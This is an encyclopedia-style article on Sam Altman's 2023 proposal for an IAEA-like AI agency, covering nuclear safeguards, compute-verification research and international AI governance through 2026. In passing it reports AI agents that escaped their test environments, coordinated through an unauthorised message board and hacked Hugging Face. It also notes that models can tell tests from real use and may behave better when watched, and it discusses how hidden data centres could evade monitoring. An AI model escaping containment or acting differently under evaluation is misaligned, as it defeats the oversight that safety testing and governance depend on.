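# Sam Altman's 2023 call for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA

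## What Altman and OpenAI proposed in May 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, twice called for international oversight of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI), both times using the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the model. He made the first call in a remark at a US Senate hearing on 16 May, and the second six days later in a short post on OpenAI's website, written with his fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March, and Congress was only beginning to work out what rules such systems needed.

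The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an independent organisation in Vienna with ties to the United Nations. The IAEA's *The "Atoms for Peace" Agency* lists three main areas of work: safety and security, science and technology, and safeguards and verification. The agency helps countries use nuclear technology and, through safeguards, checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. If a state breaks its safeguards obligations, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council. The United Nations counted 180 states under safeguards at the end of 2014. The agency has about 2,500 staff and, by CNN's count in December 2025, 181 member states. A 35-member board and a conference of all member states decide its programmes and budget.

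### The Senate hearing

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing for a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Altman testified alongside Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Elections, copyright, jobs and lawsuits took up much of the morning, and the proposal Altman pressed hardest was domestic.

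The fullest version of Altman's proposal is in the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Second, he proposed safety standards focused on dangerous abilities. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether they can copy themselves and get out "into the wild". Third, he wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

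Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the threshold for licensing should be. Altman replied that the easiest way would be to set it by compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to change as programmers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to set it by what a model can do, which he thought would be harder but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he named a model that can influence a person's beliefs or behaviour and a model that could help to create new biological agents. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want licences for what models could do in 2023, only for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. His first example is an odd choice for such a high threshold, because Marcus had already cited research at the same hearing in which chatbots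 shifted their users' opinions.

Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that a US agency also has no control over models from abroad, and asked Marcus how an international body could get the authority to regulate everyone fairly. Marcus said the question was over his pay grade. Altman then asked to respond, and told Durbin that the United States should lead and act first, but that something global had to follow. "I know it sounds naive to call for something like this," he said, but he cited a precedent: "We've done it before with the IAEA."

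Altman mentioned the IAEA only in that one sentence, and the rest of his argument was about American leverage. Training a top model takes scarce, specialised chips, and he pointed to the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive chips and the power that the United States has over the companies involved. He thought Washington could use these to set standards that other countries would have to join. He didn't explain how, but presumably a country that wanted the chips would have to accept the rules that came with them. That is quite different from the IAEA, which inspects under agreements with the states concerned, and it would work only while nobody could get good enough chips elsewhere.

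Altman softened the proposal later that morning. Senator Lindsey Graham objected that no world organisation would get this right unless it dealt with China. Altman answered that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", so long as some set of standards or controls had global effect. When Senator Peter Welch said he would trust an American agency more than international discussions, Altman said he thought the country could do both. He also told Welch that one danger of regulation was that it could slow American industry so much that China or somebody else moved faster.

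The prepared text was even vaguer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) recommended licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold, a process for keeping the safety standards up to date, and consideration of how to apply licensing globally. On the last point he mentioned "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms" but did not name the IAEA. He also did not name it, or any other international agency, in the follow-up answers he sent to senators on 22 June. In those answers, published as *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future top models, with voluntary commitments by companies before new laws took full effect. He therefore made the IAEA comparison to this committee only in a single spoken remark, and OpenAI put it in writing only on its own website.

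Of the other two witnesses, Marcus was the one who supported Altman's call for an international body. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he used his opening statement to suggest a global, neutral organisation for AI safety, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN does research but not inspections, so he and Altman backed each other with slightly different bodies in mind. Marcus also told Durbin that global coordination made commercial sense, because without it companies might have to train a separate model for each of some 190 countries. Within the United States, he wanted a Cabinet-level organisation, a safety review before wide release like the one for new drugs, and a monitoring agency that could recall products. He also warned that regulation can keep small companies out without changing anything else.

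Montgomery fundamentally disagreed. IBM favoured what she called "precision regulation", which meant regulating particular uses of AI, most strictly where the risk to people is greatest, and not the technology itself. When Graham asked whether the country should have an AI agency, she replied, "I don't think so", and argued for building on existing regulators. She later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised one. Her objection is also relevant to the international proposal. A regulator of uses has little to examine until someone puts a model to use, whereas Altman's threshold was meant to apply to models before then.

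Later in the hearing, Blumenthal warned the witnesses that the companies would easily outmaneuver a new agency if it lacked money and scientific expertise. He said he could think of five failures for every success in regulation. In Hendrix's rush transcript, the IAEA is among his examples.

### The post of 22 May

Six days later, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever outlined the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They focused on superintelligence rather than present-day AI, and defined it as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought such systems might threaten humanity's existence, and that the world could not just react to a risk of that kind after the fact. They named nuclear energy and synthetic biology as similar technologies. Their proposal had three parts.

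The three men first proposed coordination among the leading developers. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast AI capability at the frontier grows each year. They did not suggest a way to measure capability, which a yearly limit would require. The new agency, the second part of their plan, would enforce the limit.

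This was the passage that drew on the IAEA. Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority. They gave it five powers:

1. to inspect systems
2. to require audits
3. to test for compliance with safety standards
4. to restrict how far a developer may deploy a system
5. to set levels of security

The list ends with "etc." after the fifth item, so the three founders did not mean it to be complete. The plan Altman had given Kennedy also included audits, safety tests and control over release. Licensing, the core of that plan, is not on the list. But the founders wrote that developers below the threshold should be free of burdensome mechanisms such as licences, which suggests that those above it would need a licence.

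They put no number on the threshold, but they did suggest how an agency might find projects that cross it. Tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way", they wrote, and gave them some hope that the idea was workable. Their reasoning seems to be that a very large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. This is the closest the post comes to answering the objection, which Altman had raised himself, that the proposal was naive.

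The agency would be created in stages. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the rules it might one day require, individual countries would then put those rules into effect, and the international authority would come last. In their post, the founders did not explain what would move the process from one stage to the next. Although a company can take the first step alone, the last requires rival governments to let outsiders into some of their most valuable projects, and the founders did not argue that the earlier steps would make this easier.

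The third part, covered in two sentences, was technical research. The founders wrote that the world needs to be able to make a superintelligence safe, and that how to do so was an open research question. This leaves a gap in the second part, because an agency can test for compliance with safety standards only if somebody knows what the standards should be. By the founders' own account, nobody yet knew that for the systems they had in mind.

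The founders wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects would be free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. The founders judged the risks of AI at the time, including OpenAI's own products, to be in line with those of other internet technologies. These limits fit what Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the hearing, that Altman and other technology leaders welcomed some oversight but warned against rules they saw as too heavy. The founders also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds within which AI systems operate, but admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for that.

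At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley had raised the idea of halting development, citing an open letter that called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman told him that the letter had the wrong frame, and that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause for a set period. The post goes further and gives two reasons for building superintelligence. The first is the expected benefit to economic growth, education and creative work. The second is that stopping would be risky and difficult, because the gains are so large, the cost falls every year, and more and more groups are building the technology. Preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, according to the post, and even that might fail.

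This is in some tension with the proposed agency. An authority that must find every project above a threshold, anywhere in the world, itself needs a good deal of surveillance, and its job also gets harder each year as costs fall. The founders could reply that watching a few very large projects is easier than forbidding a whole line of research, but they did not make that argument in the post.

### What kind of forecast it was

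The central claim is that "we are likely to eventually need" such an agency. This is close to untestable, because "eventually" sets no date and "need" concerns what the world ought to have, whether or not it gets it. Whether governments ever set up an agency would therefore not prove the founders right or wrong.

The proposal's premise is easier to check because it gives a level of ability and a deadline. The post opens by suggesting that within ten years, by May 2033, AI systems could exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of 2023. The founders hedged here too, calling this only "conceivable".

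By December 2026, a little over a third of the way through the ten years, the prediction about expert skill had already come true in some fields. The best systems matched or exceeded most specialists in mathematics and in much of programming. Those fields suit AI because a computer can often check the answer. The founders never listed the domains they had in mind, so deciding when "some" has become "most" is a matter of judgement. The prediction about corporations is harder to assess. AI was doing a growing share of the work inside the leading AI companies, but people still directed and reviewed much of it, and the post gives no way to compare an AI system's output with a whole company's.

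## How such an agency would work, and where the nuclear comparison fails

The founders' post listed powers for the new agency but did not explain how its staff would use them. IAEA inspectors have been visiting nuclear sites since 1962, so their routine is tested, but it covers less than OpenAI's list and depends heavily on the consent of governments.

### How nuclear safeguards work

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Governments approved its Statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes that this was a tense phase of the Cold War, which is some encouragement to anyone who wants rival powers to agree on a similar body for AI.

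Under the IAEA's Statute, safeguards apply to projects the agency supports and to anything else states ask it to check. The duty to accept them comes mostly from a separate agreement, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use.

A state first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and how its facilities work, and it must describe a new plant before any material arrives there. The agency then keeps accounts of what came in, what went out and what should be left. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material itself. They count items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras that the agency has installed.

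Inspectors checking the accounts also need to know how much missing material matters. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). The agency estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form into bomb parts, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, so inspectors need to check the first two far more often.

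Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board then makes a formal finding, so a group of governments makes the final decision, not the inspectors. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the member states can suspend the state's privileges in the agency.

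The IAEA has no other penalties, and it cannot fine a state or shut down a plant. It also does not license reactors, which national regulators do. The IAEA is therefore a poor precedent for the licences Altman wanted and for the power to restrict deployment.

In the early 1990s it became clear that some states with full safeguards agreements had nuclear material and sites they had never declared. The agency had mostly checked whether declarations were correct, and now it needed to check whether they were complete. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gives it more information and wider access for that purpose, but only in states that choose to sign.

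North Korea and Iran show the limits of IAEA inspections. In the 1990s the agency found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts among the agency's successes. But detection did not stop North Korea from announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The agency once knew precisely how much enriched uranium Iran had. The Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. That is more than ten significant quantities, and inspectors should normally verify it every month. They have not done so since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency also "does not know" the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which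 inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack. The agency's Board cannot force Iran to readmit inspectors, but Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that four Western powers then used a Board meeting to press it to do so.

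Watson rejected the model in 2023 in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*. That verdict seems too sweeping, because the agency did detect North Korea's violations. Its record is weakest when a state refuses to admit inspectors, and after detection, when other governments have to act.

### Checking AI in the same way

To copy this routine for AI, an agency would need something physical to count, and most researchers in the field have settled on chips. In the usual comparison, AI chips correspond to uranium and data centres to reactors. Training runs, in which a developer uses thousands of chips to produce a model, correspond to enrichment.

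Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, developers would keep records of the training, and inspectors would check that the records matched the snapshots. The agency would also track new chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

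Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, took a framework that the IAEA uses and adapted it. Companies would confidentially declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. A verifier would then have to establish four things:

1. The developers really did the work they declared.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
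4. There are no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will target the weakest of these checks, so the system is only about as good as that check.

Large training runs are a promising target because they need so many chips and so much power. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power use of 10,000 such chips at about 10 megawatts, so this run would draw about 29 megawatts continuously.

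A site that size is usually noticeable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. Satellites also don't need the other country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis, and they assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. They could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the example above.

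After finding a data centre, the agency would still have to work out what it was being used for. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports some success in recognising training from a site's electricity use. Operators could disguise training, but the most effective disguise tested nearly doubled the computing needed and still usually failed within a day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world, so that a verifier can compare it with what the owner declared. Both methods apply only to sites the agency has already found.

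For new chips, the agency could start at the factory, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to the process. Uranium, by contrast, is mined in many countries. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks that governments could introduce within about a year on where exported chips are, who has them and what they do. They wrote with American export controls in mind but thought the same checks could support an international agreement.

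The chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to account for most of the rest, but to leave about a million untraced. Those would be enough for more than thirty runs like the one above, if anyone could gather them all in secret.

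Much of the technology for checking chips from the inside is not ready. Baker and colleagues think that until much more research is done, a determined state could probably get around both the security features built into chips and the monitoring devices attached to them. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that letting inspectors into data centres can often make up for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

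The kind of agency that could start soonest is also the most intrusive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to inspectors delayed arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and intelligence instead. It suggests starting with trial audits of data centres, in which inspectors might examine only a random sample of chips for signs of tampering.

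### Where the comparison fails

Critics challenged the comparison within weeks of OpenAI's post. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, wrote that the two technologies were too different for the nuclear model to work at all well. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accepted that safeguards give real confidence about nuclear material. But he argued that states act together only when they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. In his view, everyone could see what a nuclear bomb does, but nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world.

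Baker and colleagues point out that opinion can change quickly. The Cuban Missile Crisis pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards cooperation, and they think an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss might do the same. That is plausible, but it would mean waiting for a disaster or something close to one, which OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid.

Even governments that agreed on the threat would need a way to measure it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which limit the computing a developer may use for training. The limits range from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. By the same arithmetic as before, a run at the strictest limit needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, and a site that small looks like any other commercial building from the air.

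Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that the IAEA's "significant quantity" is also partly a convention. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the common understanding of it as enough material for one Nagasaki-type weapon, while the IAEA's own definition is more cautious. But the convention at least starts from physics. For AI, the best available substitute is to use the amount of computing to decide which models to examine more closely, and then test those models for particular dangerous abilities. Baker and colleagues admit that existing tests are limited and that nobody has yet worked out how to write technical rules that capture the danger.

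Dual use makes this harder. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, but measuring uranium enrichment can help tell them apart. The Russian fuel in Iran's Bushehr power station is enriched to 4.5%, and weapons-grade uranium to about 90%. No instrument gives a similar reading for a trained model, and the same model may help both a chemistry student and a poisoner. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison altogether. Baker and colleagues suggest a rule requiring safety tests before wide release, which would avoid some of this difficulty because it restricts what a particular model may do and leaves the technology legal.

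The computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes. If better methods made the 10²⁶ run ten times more efficient, it would take 2,900 chips and about 3 megawatts, well below the size that satellites reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as computing requirements fall. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones should remain effective for longer.

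Baker and colleagues accept that no agency could keep a given level of AI ability out of reach forever. They want the agency to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments learn about a new danger and can prepare defences before it spreads. This is a good answer, but it gives the agency a different purpose from the IAEA, which tries to keep nuclear material out of weapons indefinitely. The AI agency would mostly give governments time to prepare.

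Developers can also make a model more capable after its original training run, through extra training, better tools or more computing time for each answer. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would set a separate, lower limit for later training, and another would require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable. Such rules would be difficult to enforce, because later changes can take much less computing than the original run.

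Copying is even harder to control. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, leaves the original in place. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. An agency could require strong security beforehand, one of the powers OpenAI listed, and could monitor the chips needed to run copies. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model takes relatively few chips. Monitoring would therefore give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant sites.

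Of the objections to such an agency, the risk to trade secrets has the most promising technical answer. The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to reveal industrial secrets, but that promise may not reassure an AI company whose methods are worth billions and fit on a small drive. Baker and colleagues put more hope in Confidential Computing, a security feature that some chips already have. It lets an outsider run an agreed test on a model without seeing the weights, and the result can be as brief as pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic. Baker and colleagues suspect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, so rival states would need something stronger.

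Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* adds that private companies dominate AI. This difference seems less serious, because a government that signed an agreement could make the companies on its territory comply.

The nuclear comparison probably fails most over who must accept inspection. The non-proliferation treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept full safeguards. The five nuclear powers it recognises, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, only volunteer selected sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An agency for the most powerful AI would have to begin with the leaders, above all the United States and China, which an exact copy of the IAEA's system would largely exempt.

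Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent, since each side was checking an equal. Baker (2023) studied that record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and was cautiously hopeful, concluding that with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI development need be no harder than the problems nuclear negotiators had solved. The preparation would include ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a partial system that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to. Neither measure would settle how to respond to a violation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that enforcement is difficult when relations between states are bad, and that diplomacy moves slowly compared with AI.

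### Other models

An inspectorate is only one option. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes four types of institution, two of which would need no inspectors. One of these is a scientific panel similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. Such a panel could help with Stewart's objection, because it might give states a shared view of the danger, but it could not check whether anyone was keeping their commitments.

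The other is a joint laboratory like CERN, which Marcus had mentioned to the Senate. An article in Lawfare describes two versions. Ian Hogarth, the chair of the UK AI Safety Institute, proposed an "Island" where a joint international team would study superintelligence in a highly secure facility. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed a "CERN for AI" for the final years of work on AGI. Partners in a shared laboratory could see what it was building. But the plan does little about projects elsewhere, so it would still need either an inspectorate or a rule that everyone with enough chips must join. Perhaps for this reason, Hassabis has also cited the IAEA as a model, as Horowitz and Kahn note.

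Robert Trager and colleagues used civil aviation as a model in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, rather than inspecting every airline. A new AI organisation would similarly certify countries whose own regulators met an agreed standard. Members would refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or to import products that relied on AI from them.

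This approach handles enforcement better than the IAEA does, because countries that fail the standard lose trade without a Security Council vote. It also resembles Altman's argument about chips as leverage. But shutting out a small country is much easier than shutting out the United States or China. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* finds that international leaders, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, have most often suggested some form of global AI agency.

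## The international bodies and agreements created since 2023

By December 2026 governments had not created the kind of agency Guterres and OpenAI's founders wanted. They had held four summits, agreed on a human rights treaty, and set up a network of testing institutes, a UN scientific panel and a channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents, but none of these can give orders to an AI developer.

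### The summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, less than six months after OpenAI's post. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They accepted that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberately or by accident. They promised to study the risks together and to develop policies in response, which could differ from country to country. The declaration includes no inspections, limits or deadlines. It was valuable because the United States and China endorsed the same description of the danger, which partly answers Stewart's objection that states only act together once they agree on a threat.

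The Bletchley governments also commissioned a review of the evidence, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern AI, chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Like the reports of the UN's climate panel, it summarises research and recommends no policies. The second edition found that it had become more common for models to tell a test apart from real use. This is awkward for any testing agency, because such a model may behave better during a test than it does afterwards.

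At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made safety pledges, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for when a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. This agreement was the closest the summits came to the threshold in OpenAI's plan. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the agreement. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

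The statement from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, is mostly about wider access to AI, jobs and energy use, and contains no thresholds. About sixty countries, including China, signed it, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

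More than eighty countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The hosts got both signatures with a voluntary text that asks very little of signatories and deals mainly with spreading AI's benefits through skills, shared resources and access for poorer countries. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

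The official titles have also moved away from the word "safety". Bletchley was a "Safety" summit, Paris an "Action" summit and New Delhi an "Impact" summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and four months later the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The Network of testing institutes

Governments have cooperated more on testing than on any of the other four powers. In November 2024 they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links the government bodies that test advanced models. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, one of the two countries that matter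 most, is not a member.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government attributed the change to "evolving priorities". MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The new name probably also made membership easier for an American administration that had already dropped the word "safety" at home.

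The members have no shared right to see a company's model. Each institute must negotiate access or rely on its own government's laws, as the EU can under its AI Act. The members do share testing methods. For example, Singapore led a joint test of two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five kinds of harm: breaches of privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, misuse of intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. Both another AI model and human reviewers graded the answers.

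The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the reliability of the automated grader also varied. An inspector who tested only in English, or who trusted the automated grades everywhere, could therefore pass a model that was unsafe for many of its users. The testers chose models they could download without anyone's permission, so they avoided the hardest problem an agency would face, which is getting that permission. Nine of the ten members took part, and the United States was not among those named.

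In San Diego the members agreed on several basic principles, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Testers should decide what a test is for before they design it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain their results are. They should also check for mistakes, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did.

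Members did not agree on whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. They had no settled way to test a complete AI system, with its tools and connections, rather than just the model at its core. They also had not decided how much to publish when the details might help somebody reproduce a dangerous ability.

The first of these matters most for OpenAI's plan, because an agency can't say which result is a failure without an account of how a high score leads to harm. Nuclear inspectors use the "significant quantity" for this purpose. The Network has made progress on measurement but has not agreed on which result should stop a release.

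Its first best-practice document followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul during a large machine-learning conference. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document is written for independent testers outside government and covers how to choose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), keep settings and scoring comparable between laboratories, and keep proper logs. It also covers "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who gives up too early will report that a model lacks an ability it has, so a company that wanted a lenient result would have reason to hire that tester.

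Members also published answers to some of the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold test material on weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks. France's institute advised testers with little money to first ask what decision their results would change, then run quick tests, and test further only where those found something. The Network plans to work next on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. None of this work is binding, but it is the groundwork that an international testing body would need.

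### The United Nations

A UN advisory body directly considered the idea of an agency in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), but did not recommend one at that stage. It said states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. This position is close to OpenAI's "eventually", and just as vague about what would trigger the need for an agency. The advisory body proposed lighter measures for now, and the General Assembly created two of them in August 2025.

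The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve as individuals and not for their governments. The UN General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel's job is to produce assessments that inform policy without prescribing it, much as Bengio's group does, but its mandate comes from the General Assembly.

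The Panel was soon writing about real accidents. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes a brief that the Panel published in September, as the General Assembly opened. The brief detailed how a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. This work is useful, and no single government controls the Panel. But the Panel cannot enter a laboratory or demand a company's records, so it depends on what companies disclose and outsiders discover.

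The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every member state, to be held in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs produce a non-binding summary. The Dialogue has none of the five powers, but it gives countries without large AI companies a place to be heard, which the founders' post did not provide for.

Interest at the UN has grown. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation, and the Security Council discussed the risks of frontier AI the same week. American opposition has grown too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has a veto on the Council, so while it holds that view, the Council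 could not back up an AI agency's inspectors as it is supposed to back up the IAEA's.

### A treaty and a Chinese proposal

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only one of these agreements designed to be legally binding. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the signatories include the United States, Britain and the EU. Countries that ratify it must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also have a process for assessing risks and consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium.

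The convention does little for OpenAI's purpose. It excludes national defence, lets countries exempt their national security work, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use, which would include a superintelligence in training. The convention is nearer to what IBM's Montgomery asked the Senate for, because it concentrates on how AI is used and leaves supervision to each country.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a different kind of organisation in July 2025, at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. His world AI cooperation organisation, likely to be based in that city, would have no inspectors. The proposal emphasised sharing the technology with developing countries and coordinating rules. The leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand attended the same conference a year later, and *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) argues that China was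 filling a gap left by the Trump administration's lack of interest in allies. That may well be right about diplomacy, but an IAEA for AI would need China to let foreigners examine its own best models, and hosting a conference does not show that it would.

### Washington and Beijing

No agency could work without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, so their direct talks probably matter more than any of the larger gatherings. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and the two countries took up the subject again in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the September discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism.

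President Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later. Both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a channel for communicating about incidents, and steps to improve crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, but the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

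A bigger problem is that neither side defined an incident. US officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the American fact sheet does not explain the word, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. By mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

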